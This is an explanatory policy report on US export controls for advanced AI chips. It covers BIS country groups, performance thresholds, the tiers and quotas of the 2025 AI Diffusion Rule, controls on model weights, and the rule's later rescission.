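# Using chip export tiers and security conditions to limit which countries can build frontier AI

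## What is being controlled, and why access to chips matters to a new entrant

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States applies them to the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS aimed its first AI chip controls, in October 2022, at China. Since October 2023 it has also required licences for sales to some countries on good terms with Washington, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

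Supply gating makes a country's access to these chips depend on its category, a quantity limit or conditions it accepts. It most affects middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with enough money, energy or talent to matter in AI. Some of them may want frontier entry, meaning that they or their companies become able to train models near the current best under their own control.

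### Why training takes so many chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them until the model predicts text well. Nearly all of this work is repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 3,000 years to train the model, while 16,000 of them, roughly the number Meta used, would need ten weeks.

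Memory matters as well as speed. The weights of a model that size alone fill about ten H100s, so the developer spreads the model over many chips, which exchange partial results through very fast links. Ordinary processors, or good chips scattered across a country, are poor substitutes for one dense cluster. A developer with weaker chips can still buy more of them, but will use more electricity and floor space and lose more time to communication. A shortage of the best chips therefore makes entry more expensive but does not entirely prevent it.

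*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that training a leading model becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive every year, and that two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. At that pace, a leading training run costs four to twelve times as much after two years, so a stock of chips that would put a newcomer near the frontier today will not keep it there.

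### Who makes the chips, and how US law reaches them abroad

Few companies can make such chips, and they are in a handful of countries. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, produce most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. American firms also supply much of the design software and many of the other factory tools. Each step depends on technique developed over decades and on factories that cost billions of dollars, so a middle power cannot replace this supply chain in a few years, even with heavy spending.

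BIS claims jurisdiction over chips made abroad, including in Taiwan, through the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made chip falls under the EAR if it is bound for a destination or customer that the rule covers and was made either directly with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Since every leading chipmaker uses American tools, the rule can apply to practically every advanced AI chip. BIS has used rules of this kind more broadly since 2020, against Russia as well as China, according to the legal alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. A manufacturer that ignored the rule would risk losing its supply of American equipment.

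### Licences, Country Groups and the headquarters test

An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter names the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS reviews the application with other departments. The outcome depends heavily on the presumption BIS starts with. An exporter should expect approval under a presumption of approval unless officials find a problem, and refusal under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review has no stated presumption either way. BIS can also publish licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying if it meets set conditions.

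Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into Country Groups, which it lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A:5 contains the most trusted partners. The D groups cover countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missile technology (D:4), and countries under a US arms embargo (D:5). China is in D:5. In 2023 Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both in D:3 and D:4.

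Since October 2023 BIS has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in its groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6, which are groups of partners. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries covered by this rule. BIS had drawn up the groups for other purposes, so they fit this one loosely. The Gulf states, for example, were covered because they were in a group about missiles. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Malaysia and Singapore were not covered until November 2026, when BIS added them and three other countries by name, citing the risk of diversion, in which controlled chips reach a user or country outside the terms of their licence.

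Group membership can also change for reasons unrelated to chips. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026). Under the 2023 wording, exporting AI chips to a country in A:5 requires no licence. BIS still requires one for the UAE unless the transaction involves only companies it has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

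If the controls depended only on a data centre's location, a Chinese company could get around them by buying chips for one in Frankfurt. BIS therefore also considers where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Any firm that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, faces the licence requirement wherever its data centre is.

### How the regulations measure a chip

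BIS defines the chips it controls by performance, so that a new product name does not escape the rule. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of two is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers, in bits. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

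Nvidia's data sheet gives the H100 a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of two, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The chip does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but each counts half as much, so the TPP is the same.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applies the upper band of control to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, which just includes Nvidia's older A100 at 4,992. The band also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The bureau added the density test to stop buyers from building an equally powerful cluster out of many small chips. A lower band covers weaker data-centre chips on easier terms.

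The aggregate TPP of a shipment or data centre is the sum of its chips' TPPs, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Dividing the aggregate by 15,800 converts it into H100-equivalents. BIS's November 2026 limit of 12 million for data centres that serve Chinese customers is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The conversion is convenient but somewhat crude, because Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but larger, faster memory, which helps a good deal when a company runs a finished model for customers.

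### Hosting chips, controlling them and training with them

Politicians and companies often mean different things when they say a country "has AI". The simplest meaning is that there are chips on its soil. If an American cloud company owns and operates a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the UAE gains investment, faster local service and some legal power over the building, but the American company still decides who uses the chips and for what.

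Chips that a country's own firms control are different, because those firms can move computing power from ordinary customers to a training run. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is the most important example in the Gulf. Firms can also control chips outside their home country, which is the reason for the headquarters test. Control also comes in degrees. With remote access, a customer uses chips over a network without possessing them, usually by renting, and can train a model until the provider ends the contract. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model, released in 2023, on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon, equivalent to about 1,300 H100s. The model ranked behind the best models of that year.

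For a long time, BIS did not restrict such renting. It had advised that a company selling computing capacity is not exporting, because it ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule departs from that position for large customers headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

Besides chips, training a frontier model takes engineers who have done it before, data, a great deal of electricity, and money for the runs that fail. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that small and middle powers can realistically control how they run models (inference), their data, and the rules for using both. They think only a handful of states can train models at the leaders' pace.

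Most countries depend on AI models developed abroad, and the supplier's government can cut off their access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Models with published weights are safer from this kind of cutoff, because users who have downloaded a copy can keep running it on whatever chips they have.

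The number of chips inside a country's borders is therefore a poor guide to whether it can build frontier AI. A country might host a huge foreign-run cluster but be unable to train anything on it, while another with few data centres might train models on rented machines.

### From China to the Gulf

When BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, it argued that advanced chips, and the AI models trained on them, could help China design weapons of mass destruction, improve military planning and monitor its own population. The controls required a licence to sell the best AI chips to China, and BIS extended this requirement to Macau in January 2023. The limits combined a chip's computing speed with the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which had slower links but kept their speed at AI arithmetic.

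A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the limits and extended them to more countries. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It wanted to obstruct diversion through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), the UAE and Saudi Arabia fitted this description, as both wanted large amounts of computing power and had close relations with Beijing.

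The licence requirement gave American officials bargaining power even where their stated policy was to approve exports. When BIS extended the requirement to more countries, it promised a presumption of approval for most of them and kept the presumption of denial for D:5 destinations, Macau, and companies headquartered there. The United States nevertheless granted the UAE some licences only after months of negotiation, in which G42 agreed to give up Chinese investments and equipment.

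The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the 2023 extension by pointing to China and did not claim that an Emirati or Saudi frontier model would itself be dangerous. By January 2025, when the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers of countries, BIS also wanted to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and of large chip clusters, and the White House spoke of "keeping frontier training at home". Stopping diversion and limiting which countries can build frontier models are separate goals. A well-guarded data centre in Riyadh that no Chinese company could access would meet the first goal but might undermine the second if Saudi engineers controlled it.

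### Denial, punishment and the question

In 1959 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of discouraging an adversary. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm whoever takes an action, as a nuclear power does when it promises to retaliate. Deterrence by denial makes the action unlikely to succeed, so a sensible government does not try it. Applied to AI, punishment might mean sanctions, or sabotage of a data centre, against a state that tries to build a frontier model. Restricting chips is mainly denial, but the United States can also offer chips to a government that accepts its terms, which weakens that government's reasons for building alone. Snyder's scheme does not cover such offers. The approach depends on there being no other seller. American chip companies argued in 2025 that strict limits would hand the market to Chinese suppliers, while Biden officials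 replied that China could not yet export AI chips in quantity. The question is whether conditions on the supply of chips can keep middle powers from building frontier AI, and do so well enough that threats against them are unnecessary.

The main events so far:

- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the licence requirement to other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and adopts the headquarters test.
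- **13 January 2025:** The Biden administration releases the AI Diffusion Rule, with three tiers of countries.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS moves some AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **10 July 2026:** BIS issues the rule that places the UAE in Country Group A:5.
- **19 November 2026:** BIS formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and begins to restrict remote access.

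## Sorting countries and capping quantities: the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule, so exporters never had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text remained in the regulations, and CustomsMobile's copy still showed its limits in August 2026. No other US rule has set out in such detail how much AI computing power suppliers may sell to each foreign country.

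### What an exporter had to work out

Before the rule, sellers of data-centre AI chips needed a licence to export to about 40 countries and to companies based in embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the requirement worldwide but created exceptions that let many sales go ahead without an application. The bureau wanted to see where the chips were going and who would use them. As in 2023, it also cited Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries.

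An exporter would first have checked whether the chip was covered. The worldwide requirement applied to the upper performance band, which includes the H100, while weaker data-centre chips kept their old treatment. One exception exempted powerful chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. Another let private companies receive chips to develop, produce or store them, provided the finished products went to customers outside the embargoed countries. Without this second exception, chips sent to a packaging plant in Malaysia would have counted against Malaysia's quota even though they were only passing through.

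The exporter then needed to know where the chips would physically go and where the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. Together, these locations put the sale into one of three categories. The categories became known as tiers, although BIS did not call them that in the rule. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, called them "prohibited" countries, "whitelisted" countries and "all other countries".

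Tier 3 consisted of the D:5 countries and Macau. For these, and for companies based there, BIS kept its existing presumption of denial.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company located and headquartered in these countries could buy any number of chips without a licence after signing a certificate. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies from other countries, and not to rent those companies enough computing power to train a model above a set size. A Saudi company therefore could not have avoided its own country's quota by renting newly bought chips in a French data centre to train a very large model.

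All other countries were in Tier 2. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts about 120 of them, though subtracting the countries in the other two tiers from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves closer to 150.

The headquarters test, which had previously mattered only for companies from embargoed countries, now also separated Tier 1 companies from Tier 2 companies. An Emirati firm building a data centre in France could not use the Tier 1 exception and had to apply for a licence. Two paragraphs of the rule overlapped in this case. One set a presumption of approval for shipments to any Tier 1 country, and the other put companies based in Tier 2 under the quotas. An American firm building in Warsaw could not use the exception either, because its chips would leave Tier 1, but it had other routes.

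### Who was left out

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1. The 17 in Tier 2 included Poland, Portugal, Austria, the Czech Republic and Greece. Tier 2 also included Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and all the Gulf monarchies.

The effect of Tier 2 status depended on a country's previous access to chips. Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore had been able to import H100s without a US licence, so the rule imposed a new cap on them. Saudi Arabia and the UAE already needed licences, and for them the rule replaced open-ended negotiation with a published quantity and a published way to get more, which Gulf buyers might reasonably have preferred.

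### The limits, in chips

BIS set every limit in TPP, converted here at 15,800 for each H100:

| Limit | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Tier 2 country quota, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same quota if the government signs an agreement | up to 1.58 billion | up to 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
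| The same, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Each company limit is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, a slightly more precise score for the H100, so BIS appears to have chosen round numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP. Buyers of newer chips would have reached the limits with fewer of them. Nvidia's next-generation B200 scores about 36,000, so the country quota would have allowed about 22,000 of them.

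The country quota capped the total installed over three years and did not renew annually. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards it, and chips that broke, went missing or left the country stopped counting. BIS would routinely approve applications until the quota was full and refuse them afterwards. It planned to post a running total for each country on its website.

A government could have its country's quota raised by up to 100 per cent by giving Washington assurances that it would protect the chips. BIS reserved a list in the regulations for countries that had done so, but the list was empty when the rule came out.

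The largest quantities were open to validated end users, data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance. BIS had created this status for data centres in October 2024 and now divided it in two. National status allowed a company to build in one named country, up to the rising limits in the table, and the company had to apply again for each further country. Universal status was for companies based in Tier 1, including the American cloud providers, and covered every country outside Tier 3 with a single approval. Universal end users had no fixed number of chips. They were subject to shares of their own total instead:

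- They could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside Tier 1.
- They could place no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1.
- Those headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of it there.

Both kinds had to meet the rule's security standards for buildings, networks and staff. Their chips did not count against the country's quota, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

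BIS said it based the national limits on an estimate of how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models over the following three years, and set each limit about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind. It described the country quota more loosely, as enough for any model short of the frontier. The calculation suggests that BIS wanted to keep even well-guarded data centres in countries such as India behind the leaders, as well as to prevent diversion.

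### An order of 5,000 H100s

A company in a Tier 2 country that wanted 5,000 H100s, which amount to 79 million TPP, would have had several ways to get them.

The small-order exception would not cover the whole order at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) limited each buyer to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Three years' allowance was 80.7 million TPP, so a buyer could have collected all 5,000 between 2025 and 2027 without a licence. The exporter had to sell directly, without a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's certificate that it was within its limit. It also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get around it by ordering through subsidiaries. The government notice *New BIS License Type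 C75* gave exporters a code for declaring these shipments.

Small orders did not count towards the country quota, because BIS counted only the chips it had licensed, and it did not limit the number of small buyers. Thirty unrelated companies in one country, each buying its full allowance, could have imported more than 50,000 H100s in a single year, as many as the country's quota for all three years. They would have owned thirty separate clusters, and the exception did not let them transfer chips to one another. BIS evidently regarded one big cluster as dangerous and many small ones as harmless, a judgement that depends on nobody finding a good way to pool the small ones.

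If the customer wanted all its chips together, the exporter could apply for an ordinary licence, but had to attach a purchase order. BIS would normally license only the quantity in that order, for one year instead of the usual four, which made it harder for a buyer to reserve part of the quota before it had a real use for the chips. The order would have taken up a tenth of the country's quota of 790 million. Ten such orders would have exhausted the quota, and BIS would have refused further applications until the end of 2027. The rule gave the importing government no way to choose between applicants, so a national university that applied late could have lost its place to a cryptocurrency company that applied early.

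If the government had signed an agreement and received the full increase, the same order would have used a twentieth of the quota. The buyer could not secure the increase alone, but the exporter could tell BIS in its application that it wanted a higher quota and name the officials to contact.

The customer could also have applied for national validated status. The company limit in early 2025 was 40,000 H100s, so an order for 5,000 would have left plenty of room to grow, and the customer would no longer have competed with other companies for the country's quota. It would have had to pass an interagency review, report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year and accept inspections. The status also depended on the customer's government. Under one part of the rule, Washington "may" seek assurances before granting it, but the guidelines required an arrangement between the two governments, and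 BIS could withdraw the status if either side ended that arrangement.

Finally, an American cloud company with universal status could have put the 5,000 chips in the country and rented them to the customer. Under the 7 per cent limit, it would have needed at least 71,400 H100s' worth of chips worldwide, a modest number for the biggest providers. It would also have had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre, and it could not have let the customer use them to train a model above the threshold. For any other use, this would probably have been the easiest route.

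With company-wide approval from BIS, a firm with a million H100s' worth of chips could have placed 70,000 in one Tier 2 country, more than the country's entire quota. The rule was therefore much tighter on chips that a Tier 2 country's own firms controlled than on chips that American firms operated there. The White House stated this preference openly in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calling it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails".

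### The control on model weights

BIS also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, because limits on chips would achieve little if a country could obtain a finished model. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary storage drive, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it.

The control covered closed-weight models, those whose weights are unpublished, if they were trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, about 2.6 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. BIS used training operations as its measure because the number generally rises with a model's ability and developers budget it before training begins, though it acknowledged that a better measure might appear. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world, too late to control, and because government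 experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

The rule required a licence to export these weights to any country, and BIS would by default refuse companies based outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 had an exception that let them store the weights in any country outside Tier 3 if the facility met the security standards. An American developer could have kept its best model on its own secured servers in Singapore to serve Asian customers, while a Singaporean company generally could not have obtained a copy. The rule did not restrict customers in any country from using a model over the internet through the developer's interface. It also let regular foreign employees of Tier 1 companies work with the weights without a licence, which mattered to American laboratories with many foreign engineers.

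BIS also extended the control to models trained abroad. Its new foreign direct product rule applied US law to weights that a developer had produced on controlled chips, even in its own country. A French developer could have relied on the Tier 1 exception. A Saudi developer that trained a closed model above the threshold could have kept it without a licence. It would have needed one to send the weights abroad or transfer them to another company in Riyadh, and BIS would probably have refused.

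The rule exempted open model weights. The Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover published information, and BIS added that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, because they let small firms build products, such as translation services, that they could not develop from scratch, and let independent researchers study a model's safety. Users could adapt a published model without triggering the control if the additional training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used in the original training, whichever was greater.

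The exemption for published weights also moved the threshold for closed models. BIS did not control closed weights less capable than the best published model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. If a developer had published a model as good as the leading closed ones, most of the control would have lapsed immediately. BIS justified controlling closed weights by arguing that a terrorist group that obtained them even once might keep their capabilities permanently, which is equally true of published weights. The exemption therefore depended on open models remaining less capable than closed ones. BIS promised to watch for greater risks but set no threshold for acting. A strong open model would have let a middle power get around the control without bargaining with Washington.

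### What the categories tracked

Under BIS's criteria for Tier 1, a government had to have taken measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. When BIS applied the same list of 18 to model weights, it instead described the ecosystem as one that would encourage activities with economic benefits. It published no assessment of any individual country, so outsiders could only test possible explanations against the list.

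The risk of diversion to China explains part of the tier list. Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE are trading centres with close commercial ties to China, so it makes sense to watch large shipments there. It is harder to see why Portugal was a greater risk than Spain. All EU members apply the same regulation on dual-use exports, though national authorities issue the licences, and goods move between members without customs checks. The tiers therefore divided a single market. On the day the rule came out, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about limits on some member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS also put Taiwan in Tier 1, although analysts had found a processor die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip in October 2024.

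The rule's tiers also differ from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) own older list of trusted partners, Group A:5. *Part 740* includes Austria, the Czech Republic, Greece and India in that group, but the rule put all four in Tier 2. If BIS had found new evidence against those countries, it did not publish it.

Alliances do not explain the tiers well either. "Close allies" is a convenient name for Tier 1, but a defence treaty with the United States was neither necessary nor enough to join it. Of the 31 other NATO members, 19 were in Tier 2, including Poland, which spends a larger share of its income on defence than the United States does. The Philippines and Thailand, both treaty allies, were also in Tier 2. Tier 1 included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no formal defence treaty with Washington.

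BIS set no limit on chip purchases by France, Canada, South Korea and Japan, which were among the countries best able to compete. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, two of the best-known developers of large language models outside the United States and China. South Korea and Japan have their own developers as well as important chip industries. The quotas applied to states such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India, which had money, energy or engineers but which Washington trusted less. The list therefore had a large gap as a general barrier to building frontier AI, and BIS presumably accepted that some allies might build it.

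A combination of trust and usefulness fits the list of exempt countries better than any single explanation. The export controls depend on chips, memory and machines made in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so capping those countries would have made little sense when the United States needed their help. Ireland hosts large data centres for American cloud companies. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States. This is an inference from the names, however, and some choices remain hard to explain. Norway was exempt and Switzerland was not, though both are rich, stable countries outside the EU with cheap hydropower and strong universities. Norway is in NATO, but so are Poland and Portugal, which were capped, and Poland's government had good reason to ask why it was treated differently from Belgium.

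Another problem was that every Tier 2 country had the same quota of 50,000 H100s. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same limit as Iceland, which has fewer than 400,000. Most small countries were unlikely to want close to 50,000 chips by 2027, so for them Tier 2 was mainly an insult. The quota did constrain India, unless its companies obtained validated status or rented chips from foreign providers. A single figure was easy to administer and spared BIS from ranking countries in public, but it didn't reflect how many chips a country needed or how much risk it posed.

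BIS also set no criteria by which a Tier 2 country such as Poland or Israel could join the Tier 1 list of 18. Tier 2 governments could earn a larger quota, and their companies could earn validated status. BIS committed to reviewing the quantities every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but it did not commit to reviewing the list.

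## Choosing between a published rule and separate deals: the May 2025 reversal

The AI Diffusion Rule placed every country in a published tier. The Trump administration inherited the rule but preferred to negotiate with governments separately. Both approaches are forms of supply gating, and each has drawbacks that the other avoids.

Under a published rule, a company in Warsaw can work out how many H100s it may buy, by when and with what paperwork, before it spends anything on land or electricity. The rule treats other companies in the same position the same way, so officials have little room to favour a friend. Washington also avoids negotiating with some 150 governments. One drawback is that the rule ranks countries publicly, which offends the governments ranked low. Another is that it must state in advance what a country has to do to get more chips, so no government has any reason to offer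 more than that.

In separate deals, US negotiators can tailor their demands to each applicant. They could require G42 to give up Chinese equipment, a demand that would make little sense for Portugal, and they can set a chip quantity that suits each country. An applicant that does not know the lowest acceptable offer may also concede more than it needs to. But negotiations take months, and outsiders seldom see the terms. Officials can reward a government for something other than guarding its chips well, such as investing in the United States. Small countries may have to wait because US officials lack the time to negotiate with them.

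Separate deals also rest on a rule of some kind. If no regulation requires a licence, US officials have nothing to withhold.

### The fight over the January 2025 rule

Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, called Nvidia the most notable AI company to speak out against the rule. On the day BIS released it, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, wrote that the rule would do nothing for American security and would control technology already common in gaming computers. The gaming complaint was overstated because BIS had exempted gaming cards. Nvidia had a stronger commercial objection, since a chip seller loses from any cap on its customers, and customers it cannot serve may eventually turn to Chinese suppliers.

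Microsoft seemed to have less to lose, because the big American cloud companies could get company-wide approval to build in Tier 2 countries within percentage limits. But its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration in February 2025 to drop the quantity limits and keep the security standards. He argued that customers in countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland would hesitate to rely on an American supplier if they doubted it could keep expanding.

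Polish ministers objected in public, as the European Commission had on the day the rule was released. Few Tier 2 countries were likely to reach their quota, so they probably worried less about the number than about what Washington might do next.

Anthropic wanted BIS to keep the rule and tighten it. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent on 29 April, the company argued that Chinese firms used shell companies in third countries to buy chips, and that only a worldwide licence requirement would stop them. It opposed even a temporary pause, because Chinese buyers were already stockpiling ahead of the May deadline. As a precedent, it cited the $16 billion of orders that Chinese buyers placed for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, shortly before Washington restricted that chip too.

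Anthropic also proposed changes:

- BIS should lower the limit of 1,700 H100s below which Tier 2 buyers needed no licence. Anthropic put an order of that size at about $40 million and thought smugglers could exploit it.
- Countries with strong data-centre security and technology controls should be able to change tiers and obtain more chips.
- Countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
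- BIS should get more money for enforcement.

The proposal on changing tiers would have filled a real gap in the rule.

Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was uneven. One of its main cases involved 53,000 chips, worth $12 million, that reached China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. At about $230 each, these were almost certainly not the kind of chip BIS wanted to cap, since Anthropic's own estimate implies a price of about $23,500 for an H100. An alleged $390 million server fraud in Singapore was more relevant, although prosecutors had not yet proved it.

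Anthropic also had an argument for the caps unrelated to smuggling. It expected too few chips and too little grid equipment for companies to build large data centres both in the United States and abroad in the near term, and it wanted the caps to keep construction at home. It thought that without them America could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. By this reasoning, BIS should cap exports even to a partner that never lets a chip reach China. The argument also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company buys a great deal of scarce computing power and competes with developers abroad. Nvidia's argument likewise suited its interest in selling computing power.

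### What the Commerce Department announced

Two weeks later, on 13 May, the administration did what Anthropic had warned against when BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and later replace it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

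BIS gave two main reasons. The requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The chip industry and Tier 2 governments had made these complaints. In its press release, BIS did not estimate either harm or explain why the caps were unnecessary against smuggling. It also did not mention keeping partners behind the frontier, which was one of the rule's two aims. Kessler promised to pursue American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while denying it to adversaries, so the administration had in effect dropped that aim.

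BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. They covered the risks of using Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend, the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models, and ways for companies to protect their supply chains against diversion. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the law firm Morrison Foerster interpreted the package as meaning more checking by exporters and more freedom for countries that the rule would have limited.

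The government's agenda of planned regulations described the promised replacement as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad securely, as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A year after the announcement, BIS had not issued a replacement.

### A rule in the regulations that BIS did not enforce

Ending a US regulation normally takes another regulation, and BIS did not publish one until November 2026. For eighteen months the January 2025 text stayed in place while BIS enforced only the requirements that predated it. Exporters still needed licences for the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that BIS had covered in 2023, and for companies that the headquarters test covered, such as Chinese ones abroad. A few examples for a large order of H100s show how far this differed from the text:

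| Buyer | Licence required in practice | Licence required by the unenforced text |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | No | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Emirati company in France | No | Yes |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |

The reversal changed little immediately for Saudi Arabia, which had needed licences since 2023. It mattered a great deal to Poland, India and Switzerland, whose companies could again buy chips without a cap. Washington lost most of its bargaining power over those three countries because their companies no longer needed licences, but it kept that power over the Gulf states. The control on model weights never took effect in practice.

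BIS also made one of its older rules unclear. In 2023 it wrote the headquarters test as a separate requirement, but in January 2025 it moved the test for the most powerful chips into the paragraph that created the worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a seller could conclude that the headquarters test had lapsed too, and that a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia could buy H100s without a licence.

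BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said that the headquarters test still applied everywhere and that the suspension covered only other buyers. It let bona fide data-centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice" and reminded exporters how to report their own violations. A legal note on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, described the reminder as a possible sign of tougher enforcement.

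BIS called the guidance a clarification. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described an opening the Commerce Department had created and left in place for a year, but could not establish how many chips had gone through it. Either way, the uncertainty concerned Chinese companies abroad, the buyers both administrations most wanted to stop.

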